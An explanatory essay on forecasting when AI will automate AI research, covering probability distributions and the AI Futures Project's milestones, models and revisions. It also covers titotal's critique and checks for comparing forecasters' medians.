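# Forecasting when AI will automate AI research: distributions, medians and disagreement between forecasters

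## What a forecast of an AI date contains

AI forecasters often argue about when AI research will be automated, meaning when AI systems will be able to do the work of the engineers and scientists who now build them. After that point, each generation of AI could do much of the work of making the next, and progress might become a lot faster, so companies, governments and safety researchers want to know how long they have. Because nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster uses a probability distribution, which assigns probability to every possible arrival date, including very late ones and "never".

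In conversation, people usually reduce all of this to a year. A forecaster who says "my median is 2028" gives the event a 50% chance of having happened by some point in 2028. If that point is the middle of the year, the forecaster thinks there is also a 50% chance that the event will still be in the future then, and may well give the calendar year 2028 less than one chance in five. The listener, however, hears that it will happen in 2028. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses this habit in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five years, and that most people treat a named year as the time when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

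### The event, and the conditions on it

A forecast date is useful only if it refers to a specified event. The event is usually called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds, but people define it differently. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see from below that they will have to walk through the cloud, and it makes sense for them to plan for it, but once the mist starts to thicken they can't agree on when they entered it.

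The forecasters with the best-documented numbers have largely stopped using the term AGI. They work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group funded by charitable donations and grants. Its core team includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, and these two have published their forecasts and changes of mind in unusual detail. The group became widely known in April 2025 with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI research takes off in 2027. Since then it has forecast milestones that are defined more narrowly than AGI.

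The earliest of these is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced its current forecasting model, specifies that the human coders in this comparison have no AI help and that the AI coders may use 5% of the company's computing power.

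Besides coding, AI research requires choosing directions, picking experiments and learning the right things from the results, a skill that the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both coding ability and research taste, so it can fully automate AI research and development. It must qualify as an AC and must also match the best human researcher's taste while using 1% of the company's computing power. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as another hiring decision, in which the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI.

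Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work, not only research. On charts where the group uses "AGI", it means TED-AI. The working test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In 2025, the group's main coding milestone was the superhuman coder (SC), which is somewhat harder to reach than AC because it also requires great speed and many copies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), a level beyond TED-AI, is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

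All of these tests are hypothetical. No company will ever have to choose between its whole engineering staff and its AI tools, so people may still disagree afterwards about when a milestone was reached. Still, the definitions are much tighter than "AGI", and it matters which one a forecaster has in mind. At the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was mid-2032. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their TED-AI medians as December 2030 and January 2035. Comparing Kokotajlo's TED-AI date with Lifland's AC date would suggest that they differ by about a year and a half, but they differ by about two and a half years on AC and about four on TED-AI.

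A forecast usually also assumes some condition, and forecasters do not always notice when they have left it unspecified. For a long time the AI Futures Project had not decided whether its dates allowed for governments stepping in to slow AI down, and its members made different assumptions. In August 2026, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) specified that the dates now assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. So a member who thinks a deliberate slowdown is likely could consistently give a median of 2028 and expect the event itself to happen later.

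### Forecasters A and B

Two hypothetical forecasters, A and B, each write down a distribution on 1 April 2026 for when a SAR will arrive. A's median is 2.25 years away, in mid-2028, and B's is 4.5 years away, in late 2030. These medians are plausible because on 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave medians of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, though for AC, a somewhat easier milestone.

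A can draw this belief as a density curve. Dates run along the bottom, and the area under the curve between any two dates is the probability that the SAR arrives between them. The curve's height at a date is a rate, measured in percentage points of probability per year, rather than a probability, since the probability of arrival at any exact instant is zero. A can also draw the same belief as a cumulative curve. Its height at each date is the probability that the SAR has arrived by then, so it starts at zero and never falls, and it is steepest where the density is highest.

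A percentile is the date at which the cumulative curve reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which A sees a 10% chance of arrival, and the median is the 50th percentile. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one.

Both forecasters use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the familiar bell curve. In effect they think in multiples. For A, the chance that the wait is less than half of 2.25 years is the same as the chance that it is more than double (about 24% each). A number called sigma sets the spread, and both use a sigma of 1.0, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between the median wait divided by 2.7 and the median wait multiplied by 2.7. Write m for the median wait in years and σ for sigma, and everything else follows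 from a few formulas:

- chance of arrival within t years = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve
- wait until the mode = m × e^(−σ²)
- wait until the mean = m × e^(σ²/2)
- wait until the 10th or 90th percentile = m × e^(∓1.28σ)

The mode is the date at which the density curve peaks or, for someone counting in whole years, the single most likely year. The mean is the average of all the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. Counting forward from 1 April 2026, the formulas give these results:

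| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| Median | mid-2028 | late 2030 |
| Mean | about the start of 2030 | about September 2033 |
| 10th percentile | late 2026 | mid-2027 |
| 90th percentile | mid-2034 | mid-2042 |
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 40% | 17% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 77% | 52% |

If someone asks A for "the year", A can honestly answer 2027, 2028 or 2030, because all three dates in A's column summarize the same forecast. A reporter who got the mode (2027) in one interview and the mean (2030) in the next would report a three-year delay, even though A's forecast had not changed.

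Comparing the modal year of one forecast with the central estimate of another can exaggerate how much the forecasters have changed their views. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, a reader commented on its blog that the headline was "a 4 year delay from 2027 to 2031", and that so drastic a slowdown had cost the forecasters some of his trust. Several newspapers made a similar comparison. But 2027 was the year of the scenario, and Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that it had been their modal year when they published, with medians somewhat later. The 2031 figure was a central estimate from the new model. The forecasters had moved to later dates, but by less than four years. By the AI Futures Project's own record, Kokotajlo's AGI median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

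A's mode is the earliest of the three dates and the mean is the latest, which indicates a right-skewed distribution, one with a peak at early dates and a long tail of late ones. Forecasts of AI dates nearly always have this shape, partly because the event can't happen before today but could happen arbitrarily far in the future.

The skew makes the mode rather odd to quote. A's density curve peaks in early 2027, but A gives only a 16% chance that the SAR will have arrived by then. In whole years, A gives 26% to 2027, 18% to 2028 and 12% to 2029. So 2027 is A's most likely year, even though A gives a 74% chance that the SAR won't arrive that year. B's probability is spread more thinly, with 2027 and 2028 tied as the most likely years at about 14% each. B's median year, 2030, gets 9%.

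This also explains how two seemingly contradictory descriptions of the AI 2027 scenario can both be right. Scott Alexander and his co-authors called 2027 their most likely year, but in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he suggested that readers treat the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was roughly an 80% chance of events going more slowly. (This is the 20th percentile on a cumulative curve of dates, and people often confuse the two.) A scenario set at the peak of a strongly skewed distribution is bound to be a fast one, and A's mode is at the 16th percentile.

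The lognormal curve assigns no probability to "never", so its cumulative probability approaches 100% over time. Forecasters may want to reserve some probability for the milestone proving impossible, or for a war or a lasting ban preventing it, and then the cumulative curve levels off below 100%. Such a forecast has no mean date, because 2030 can't be averaged with "never". It still has a median date as long as "never" gets less than half of the probability, which is one good reason why forecasters in this field mostly quote medians.

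### Kokotajlo's distribution of January 2026

Kokotajlo is known as a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon. His published curve for TED-AI, which dates from January 2026, has the same general shape as A's and B's but a heavier tail. Ord reads the main figures off it in his Forethought essay. The curve peaks in 2028, and the chance of TED-AI by then is 27%. The median is in December 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

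Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms. The term that ends in January 2029 gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. The most likely year is 2028, which falls in the present term, but the most likely term is the next one, partly because it lasts a full four years and the present term had only about three left. The most likely period therefore depends on how the calendar is divided, while the median is the same under any division.

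The terms also show what a single-year forecast would leave out. A government that planned only for the most likely term would cover 35% of the distribution. It would be unprepared if TED-AI came sooner (28%), and would give up slower work that might help if it came later (37%).

These figures are all from January 2026. By 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

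### Why the 90th percentile moves so much

The interval's other figures are specific years, but its upper end is just "after 2050". That vagueness is probably right, because the late end of these distributions is much less stable than the middle.

In Lifland's AC forecast of December 2025, for example, the group's model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062 with his chosen inputs. He then adjusted this model output for things the model leaves out, such as possible errors in the model itself and a shortage of training data. The group calls the result an all-things-considered forecast, meaning his final view of what will happen. The adjustment moved the median about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile 23 years later, to 2085.

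Much of this follows from the shape of the cumulative curve, which is almost flat in the tail, so a tiny change in height shifts the date a long way. A's density at the median is about 18 percentage points per year, so one extra point of doubt moves the median by about three weeks. At the 90th percentile the density is only about 2 points per year, and one point moves the date by five and a half months. Kokotajlo's TED-AI curve is flatter still. It gains 13 points between January 2033 and January 2037, then takes more than thirteen years to gain the next 14.

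The probability assigned to "never" has an even larger effect. If A gives it 5% and scales down the rest of the distribution to fit, the median moves about eight weeks later and the 90th percentile moves from mid-2034 to the summer of 2037. If A gives it 10%, the median is still in 2028, in early November, but there is no 90th percentile, because the curve never reaches 90%. Few people could tell by introspection whether their own probability of "never" is 5% or 10%, but the difference determines whether A's interval has an upper end.

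The evidence for late dates is thin. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecasts relied on a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The group thought it reasonable to extend that trend for at least a few more years, but said that it "wouldn't dream" of confidently doing so for thirty. Its simulations still run into the 2050s and beyond, because the remaining probability has to be assigned somewhere. In reply to a reader, it added that computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly the further out one projects. When progress is slow, each year brings less of it than the year before, and the uncertainty gets "smeared out over more years in the right tail".

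Forecasters have little evidence about the tail, so they set it largely by feel. At the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo looked at his model output, kept the median, and widened the distribution in both directions. He wanted about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. The curve that Ord read, published within weeks, has more than 10% beyond 2050. Some of that gap may come from the milestone, since the December post uses "AGI" loosely for several milestones and the curve is for TED-AI. Still, the difference is enough to move the 90th percentile from before 2050 to after it. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, also moved probability to late dates when he adjusted his AC forecast in August 2026. His model output gave 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, this felt too confident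 to him, so he cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This moved his 90th percentile from a little after January 2035 to a later, unstated date.

Figures for the more distant milestones can be very strange. One reader of the January 2026 curves for superintelligence (ASI) put the 90th percentile at 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2165 for Lifland. These numbers come only from that reader and need checking against the curves, and they should not be compared with the TED-AI interval because they are for a different milestone. Even if they are right, the thirty-year gap does not show that Kokotajlo has some reason to expect superintelligence later than Lifland does in the slow cases. Kokotajlo had the earlier median for both AC and TED-AI, and a shift of a point or two of probability could reverse the order of the two 90th percentiles.

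Asking for the probability at a fixed late date is safer than asking for the date of a high percentile. When A sets aside 5% for "never", the 90th percentile moves three years later, but the chance of no SAR by mid-2034 rises only from 10% to a little over 14%. Likewise, Kokotajlo could probably have stood by a 5% to 15% chance of no TED-AI by 2050 throughout the winter of 2025–26, while his 90th percentile may have shifted by years.

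## Turning evidence into a distribution over dates

Forecasters A and B simply chose a median and a spread. A forecaster who wants to justify such numbers usually starts with a measurable quantity that has been growing steadily, decides what level would count as reaching the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach that level. These steps involve guesses, so the forecaster replaces each guess with a range, has a computer draw values from the ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and collects the resulting dates. These dates are the model output, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever the calculation leaves out.

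The AI Futures Project has built several forecasts this way since April 2025, and its August 2026 update includes a calculation simple enough to do by hand.

### Kokotajlo's three inputs

This calculation extrapolates the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading AI companies work because they have AI. A speed-up of 1x means AI makes no difference, so the AI Futures Project tracks the surplus (the speed-up minus 1) and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. The group considers this the best simple model for predicting when the Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. Its inputs are today's speed-up, the time the surplus takes to double, and the speed-up at which an AC has arrived.

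Kokotajlo's median for today's speed-up is 2x, but the evidence is poor and varies widely. A study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April 2026 and got an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment Kokotajlo respects, privately estimated 1.7x for all the labour in AI research, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher. Better measurements may be hard to get. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, who then worked at METR, said in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that METR could no longer really measure the speed-up because nobody wanted to give up their AI.

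Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of 5 months. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the surplus grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey came when Anthropic had an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, though this would distort the growth rate only if the exaggeration were increasing. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that the doubling takes longer.

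His third input, the speed-up at AC, is 20x. The group's full model gives 32x in the median case, but he lowered the figure because the model doesn't account for the fact that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks.

The surplus has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, and at 5 months each they last 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. In general:

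months until AC = doubling time × log₂((speed-up at AC − 1) / (speed-up today − 1))

Changing one input at a time shows which of the guesses matter.

| Inputs | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Speed-up today of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
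| Speed-up today of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Speed-up at AC of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

An error in the threshold matters fairly little because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm. A forecaster who sets it too low by a factor of two is wrong by about one doubling, or five months. An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings left, so it matters more the further away the threshold is. Published estimates of today's speed-up differ enough to move the date by more than a year and a half, even though it might seem the easiest of the three to know because it is a fact about the present.

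### Why the late dates spread out

A simulation varies all the inputs at once. As an invented example, suppose that today's speed-up is 1.5x, 2x or 3x, that the doubling time is 3, 5 or 8 months, and that AC needs 10x, 20x or 40x, with each value equally likely. The 27 combinations give dates from March 2027, about 15 months before Kokotajlo's central date, to October 2030, 29 months after it. The median is still in May 2028, but the mean is in early July.

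The distribution is skewed right because the wait is the number of doublings left multiplied by the time each one takes. A longer doubling time adds more delay when many doublings remain, so high values of both inputs can push the date back a long way. Low values of both bring it forward by less, because the wait can't shrink below zero.

Real simulations do the same thing with more inputs and smoother ranges. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one that the researcher Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours. It has eight parameters, most of them with a triangular distribution, which rises linearly to a most likely value and then falls linearly. One parameter is the share of AI research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026, which Kwa put between 25% and 50%. If AI does a share f of the tasks almost instantly and people do the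 rest, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f), so this range corresponds to 1.33x to 2x. Each run then simulates how automation, the number of researchers and computing power advance AI software. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032.

Kwa also varied the inputs one at a time. The date depended mostly on how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and on how much more capability is needed to automate the next batch of tasks. Both would have to be near the pessimistic end of their ranges to push the date past 2036. The relative importance of labour and computing power hardly affected the date, because both are growing fast. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact year, since he chose the input values quickly.

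His model also stretches the late side of the distribution by assuming that computing power and the human workforce grow more slowly after 2029. Computing power for AI grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and then its growth gradually falls, from doubling each year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. The human workforce doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterwards. This slowdown delays only the runs that are still unfinished when it begins. If progress in the 27 combinations above drops to half speed at the start of 2030, the median does not move, because only three combinations are still unfinished by then, but the latest of them moves from October 2030 to August 2031.

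There are decent reasons to expect such a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying a large batch of chips takes very roughly half a year, but the next step up in scale often needs a new data centre, which usually takes one to two years. Lifland told AXRP that Anthropic's research staff had perhaps been tripling, which could not continue into the 2030s. He said his forecasts would be significantly earlier if computing power and staff could keep growing at their present rates.

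A slowdown in hardware growth matters less if AI software can improve without more hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power is the main limit on finding better algorithms, which rules out a rapid takeoff through software alone. A forecaster who accepts this assumption should have a heavy tail of late dates, because if AI research isn't automated while hardware is growing fast, nothing else will speed up progress. The tail can be thinner for someone who expects AI to take over much of the research before 2030.

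The slowdown also affects how much a forecaster can expect to learn from new evidence. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should on average make the forecast more certain. But if the evidence pointed to later dates, the group might become less confident, because more of its probability would fall during the slowdown.

### The median run and the median of the runs

In the three-input example, the run with every input at its median gave May 2028, which was also the median of all 27 runs. With several inputs, these two dates can be far apart, although people often assume they always match. They are certain to match only when there is a single input and a higher value always means a later date (or always an earlier one).

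Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to last one, two or five years. If both stages take their median time, the project takes four years. But five of the nine possible combinations take six years or more, so the project's median is six years. One five-year stage is enough to make the whole project late, because it runs three years over the stage's median and a one-year stage saves only one year.

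In early 2026, Lifland's median for AC was 2032 and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was 2035, but he told AXRP that his median for the time between them was about a year and a quarter. The median dates are further apart than that because the time until AC and the time from AC to TED-AI both have long tails, so the median of their total is longer than the sum of their medians.

Another problem arises when the inputs include a choice between two kinds of curve, because such a choice has no median. In the original timelines model for AI 2027, Lifland's median inputs gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if progress on long tasks kept accelerating and in September 2028 if it grew at a steady rate. The median of all the runs was August 2027, which matches neither date. To interpret a published "median", a reader therefore needs to know whether it comes from one run with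 median inputs or from the whole simulation.

### The AI Futures Model and its anchors

The group's main forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, dates from December 2025 and had 33 parameters by Kwa's count. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train the leading AI multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data. In the model, an AC arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, so forecasting the date requires estimating that level and how fast the world is approaching it.

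To estimate how fast AI will approach the AC, the model tracks computing power, human researchers and the help that AI itself gives to research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents this as an advantage over extending a straight line through past results, which can't account for investment slowing or AI starting to do the research. After the AC, the model also tracks research taste, because even with unlimited coding labour, research would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Lifland recalled that, in the model, infinite coding labour speeds up research by a factor of only about 15. The time from the AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) therefore depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives and how fast it improves.

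The model finds this level using an anchor, a trend that connects effective compute to the AC. At first the only anchor was METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an AC would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that implies. Small changes in the forecaster's assumptions have large effects. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the horizon he required for an AC from three years of work to one. The AI Futures Project reported that these changes, together with newer data from METR, moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

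The time horizon an AC needs is uncertain, and Lifland's estimate at the end of 2025 was over a century. The shape of the trend is an even bigger problem. If the trend is a steady exponential, each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of progress, whereas if it is superexponential, each takes less than the one before and the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date. With Kokotajlo's other December 2025 inputs held fixed, switching to a steady exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034. Kwa found, in work published by METR, that the parameter controlling this shape could move AC from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate the parameter precisely, and suggested more direct measures, such as the speed-up.

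In August 2026 the group added two anchors, and the coding speed-up became its preferred one. Like the three-input version, the full model takes today's speed-up and the doubling time as inputs, but it derives the level for AC from the milestone's definition. It also assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling slightly above 100%, so that AI can eventually do all of them. As a result, the surplus doubles faster and faster on the way to AC, and dates tend to be earlier than in the hand calculation.

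The other new anchor is the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is an indirect sign of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to its customers.

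Each forecaster weights the three anchors, with the most weight on the speed-up, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. If the anchors gave a 60%, 50% and 30% chance of an AC by some date, and their weights were 50%, 30% and 20%, the mixture would give a 51% chance. An anchor with a long tail adds to the mixture's tail even if its weight is small.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three anchors gave nearly the same AC date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This is a fairly weak reason, because the same person chose the inputs for each anchor and all three rely on the same projections of computing power and staff. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that it might have unknowingly favored its existing views. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up progress by an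 amount that even Kokotajlo's model output had given less than a 4% chance.

### Adjusting the output

A model's forecast is conditional on the model being right, so each forecaster adjusts it before publishing an all-things-considered forecast.

In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for an automated coder (AC) to mid-2032, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes he might not know about. He had good reason to, because he had made the same kind of adjustment to the original AI 2027 model. He had set his median for a superhuman coder (SC) at 2030 when that model's output was December 2028, and the later date had come to look more accurate. He adjusted less this time because the group had tested the new model much more thoroughly. The new model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms, which might fail in areas where AI can't learn well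 from AI-generated data.

In August 2026, Halstead made modest-looking cuts to his model's output that roughly doubled his probability of no AC by January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. Some of the factors he considered pointed to earlier dates. Early results from another research group suggested that AI had matched human experts' research taste on some tasks, and he expected more investment in computing power than the model did. But he also thought that getting AI to reason soundly and follow its developers' intentions might become the bottleneck, and he wanted to allow for unknown problems.

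Kokotajlo barely changed his output. He narrowed it slightly because the anchors agreed, and moved it a month earlier because of a separate check that compares real events with the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts of the scenario were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they thought 75% was closer. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

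The AI Futures Project published these final AC forecasts on 16 August 2026:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of one another, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Much of that gap must reflect differences in how much they trust the model in the slow cases.

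### titotal's critique

The original April 2025 model had more fundamental problems than failing to allow for data. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique arguing that the model's structure largely determined its result and that its uncertainty estimates were not credible.

The argument about structure concerns the superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this curve 45% of the weight, a steady exponential another 45%, and something slower 10%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and the infinite series sums to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts and whatever threshold the forecaster has chosen.

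Starting from the original model's horizon of 15 minutes, and counting 2,000 working hours in a year, the two curves reach a low and a high threshold after the following times:

| Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

These times leave out the extra acceleration from AI helping with research, which the original model included. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80 and are roughly the ones that two of the original forecasters used. Using the higher threshold instead of the lower one adds more than two years on the steady curve but less than eight months on the accelerating one. The choice of threshold therefore made little difference in nearly half of the forecasters' runs.

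The 10% was the input that did make a difference. The original model drew the first doubling time from a range, which varied the date of infinity, but used the same 10% every time. Lifland has since confirmed this to AXRP, and described the choice as picking a number that seemed "roughly reasonable". So titotal's objection to the uncertainty was correct, because a simulation's spread reflects only the uncertainty put into it, and this model left out one of the most important sources.

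AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several errors. One was a bug in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research, and fixing it alone moved the median nine months later. The bug also caused most of the model's poor fit to the past when run backwards, which titotal had criticized too. The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, including a few of the group's own, the median for SC with Lifland's inputs in this version moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

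The group still defends the superexponential curve, and now thinks the 45% it assigned to it was too low. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The group also argues that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

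A reader, a physicist, objected to this on the group's blog. He argued that no finite machine can have an infinite horizon, and that an AI that reliably did month-long tasks might already be a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project called this a reasonable view and noted that its model could represent it with a steady exponential and a lower threshold. In the table above, steady doublings up to 1.5 months of work take 45 months, and accelerating doublings up to ten years of work take 37 months. So the two sides could disagree about whether a horizon can be infinite and still give similar dates. The late forecasts come from people who combine the steady curve with a high threshold.

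titotal's broader point was that people should not make major decisions using a model with so little theory or data behind it, and should look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that people can't avoid having a forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on AI dates either way, because ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far off. This is a good defence of making forecasts, but it doesn't justify the width of that particular distribution. Lifland's separate, later forecast is the better answer there, since it did leave room for errors of the sort that titotal found.

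The December 2025 model put a wide range on the parameter that had been fixed, and Lifland gave about 10% of his weight to steady or slowing growth. It also corrected the original's assumption that doubling researchers' productivity would make AI software improve twice as fast indefinitely, which ignored that discoveries become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs and the accelerating curve, the revisions moved SC from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about two of those five years to a smaller effect from AI doing research, and roughly one year each to new estimates for the inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments. The disputed curve still strongly influenced the results until August 2026, when the group shifted most of its weight to the coding speed-up, for which the exact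 shape of the trend matters much less.

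## Finding out why two forecasters give different medians

When A says mid-2028 and B says late 2030, a listener will probably conclude that B expects slower progress in AI. That may be right, but published medians can also be years apart for reasons that have nothing to do with AI progress. Before anyone argues about the gap or averages it away, it helps to ask five questions:

1. Are both forecasts about the same milestone?
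2. Do they assume the same conditions, especially about governments or companies slowing AI down?
3. Are both numbers the same statistic, such as the median of a final forecast?
4. Did the forecasters make them at about the same time?
5. Has either forecaster already moved towards the other?

### What each check can turn up

Even forecasters can lose track of which milestone a date refers to. When Filan asked Lifland on AXRP why the AI 2027 scenario had superhuman AI arriving so soon, Lifland first asked which sort of superhuman AI he meant, because the answer depends on it. Lifland also wasn't sure whether 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's median for AGI or for superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six things that people may be timing when they talk about AI "timelines", including a system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical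 world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone.

Anthropic's official forecast shows how much guesswork a vague milestone can require. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt disagreed, but first he had to work out what the forecast meant. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he inferred from the chief executive's essays that powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research and most white-collar work that people can do remotely. He thought this about 6% likely by early 2027. He also had to guess Anthropic's probability, since "we expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" might mean 25%. He settled on about 50%, but the disagreement would be much smaller if the company meant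 25%. He wrote this in late 2025 and has since moved to earlier dates.

Conditions stated clearly in one forecast may be unclear in later ones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) stated at the top that it assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption to supply chains. The AI Futures Project's later forecasts were less clear until August 2026, when the group settled on the condition "as fast as is technically feasible". Before then, its supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some members explicitly assumed there would be none. The group thought the new condition was more informative than guessing how likely each possible slowdown was.

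Whether a forecast allows for a political slowdown can matter as much as a real disagreement about the technology. Suppose a colleague of A's shares A's whole distribution for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), but gives a 50% chance to a slowdown that would delay SAR by two years, whenever it would otherwise arrive. The colleague's median is September 2029, more than 14 months after A's. This difference comes entirely from politics, and it is over half the size of the gap between A and B.

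The choice of statistic can have a similar effect. The AI Futures Project reported that in December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his model's median for the Automated Coder (AC) as his final forecast, while Lifland's final forecast was later than his model's median. This widened the gap between them from about one year to two and a half years.

Forecasts also go out of date quickly, so comparing forecasts made at different times can misstate how much two people disagree. Kokotajlo's AC median moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026. He and Lifland were about two years apart in both April and August. But the gap is a year and a half if Kokotajlo's April median is compared with Lifland's August median, and more than two and a half years if Kokotajlo's August median is compared with Lifland's April median.

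Deference is the hardest of the five to detect, because forecasters rarely publish what they thought before hearing other people's views. Suppose B originally put the SAR nine years away, then noticed that A was well informed and moved halfway toward A's median on a logarithmic scale. B's new median would be 4.5 years away, which is what B published. The published medians differ by a factor of two, although the forecasters' own judgments differ by a factor of four, and averaging the published medians would count A's opinion twice.

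In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose his doubling time for the coding speed-up partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Anthropic's staff surveys implied a shorter doubling time, which would have made the date he calculated from three inputs six months earlier. His deference on one input may therefore have hidden six months of disagreement.

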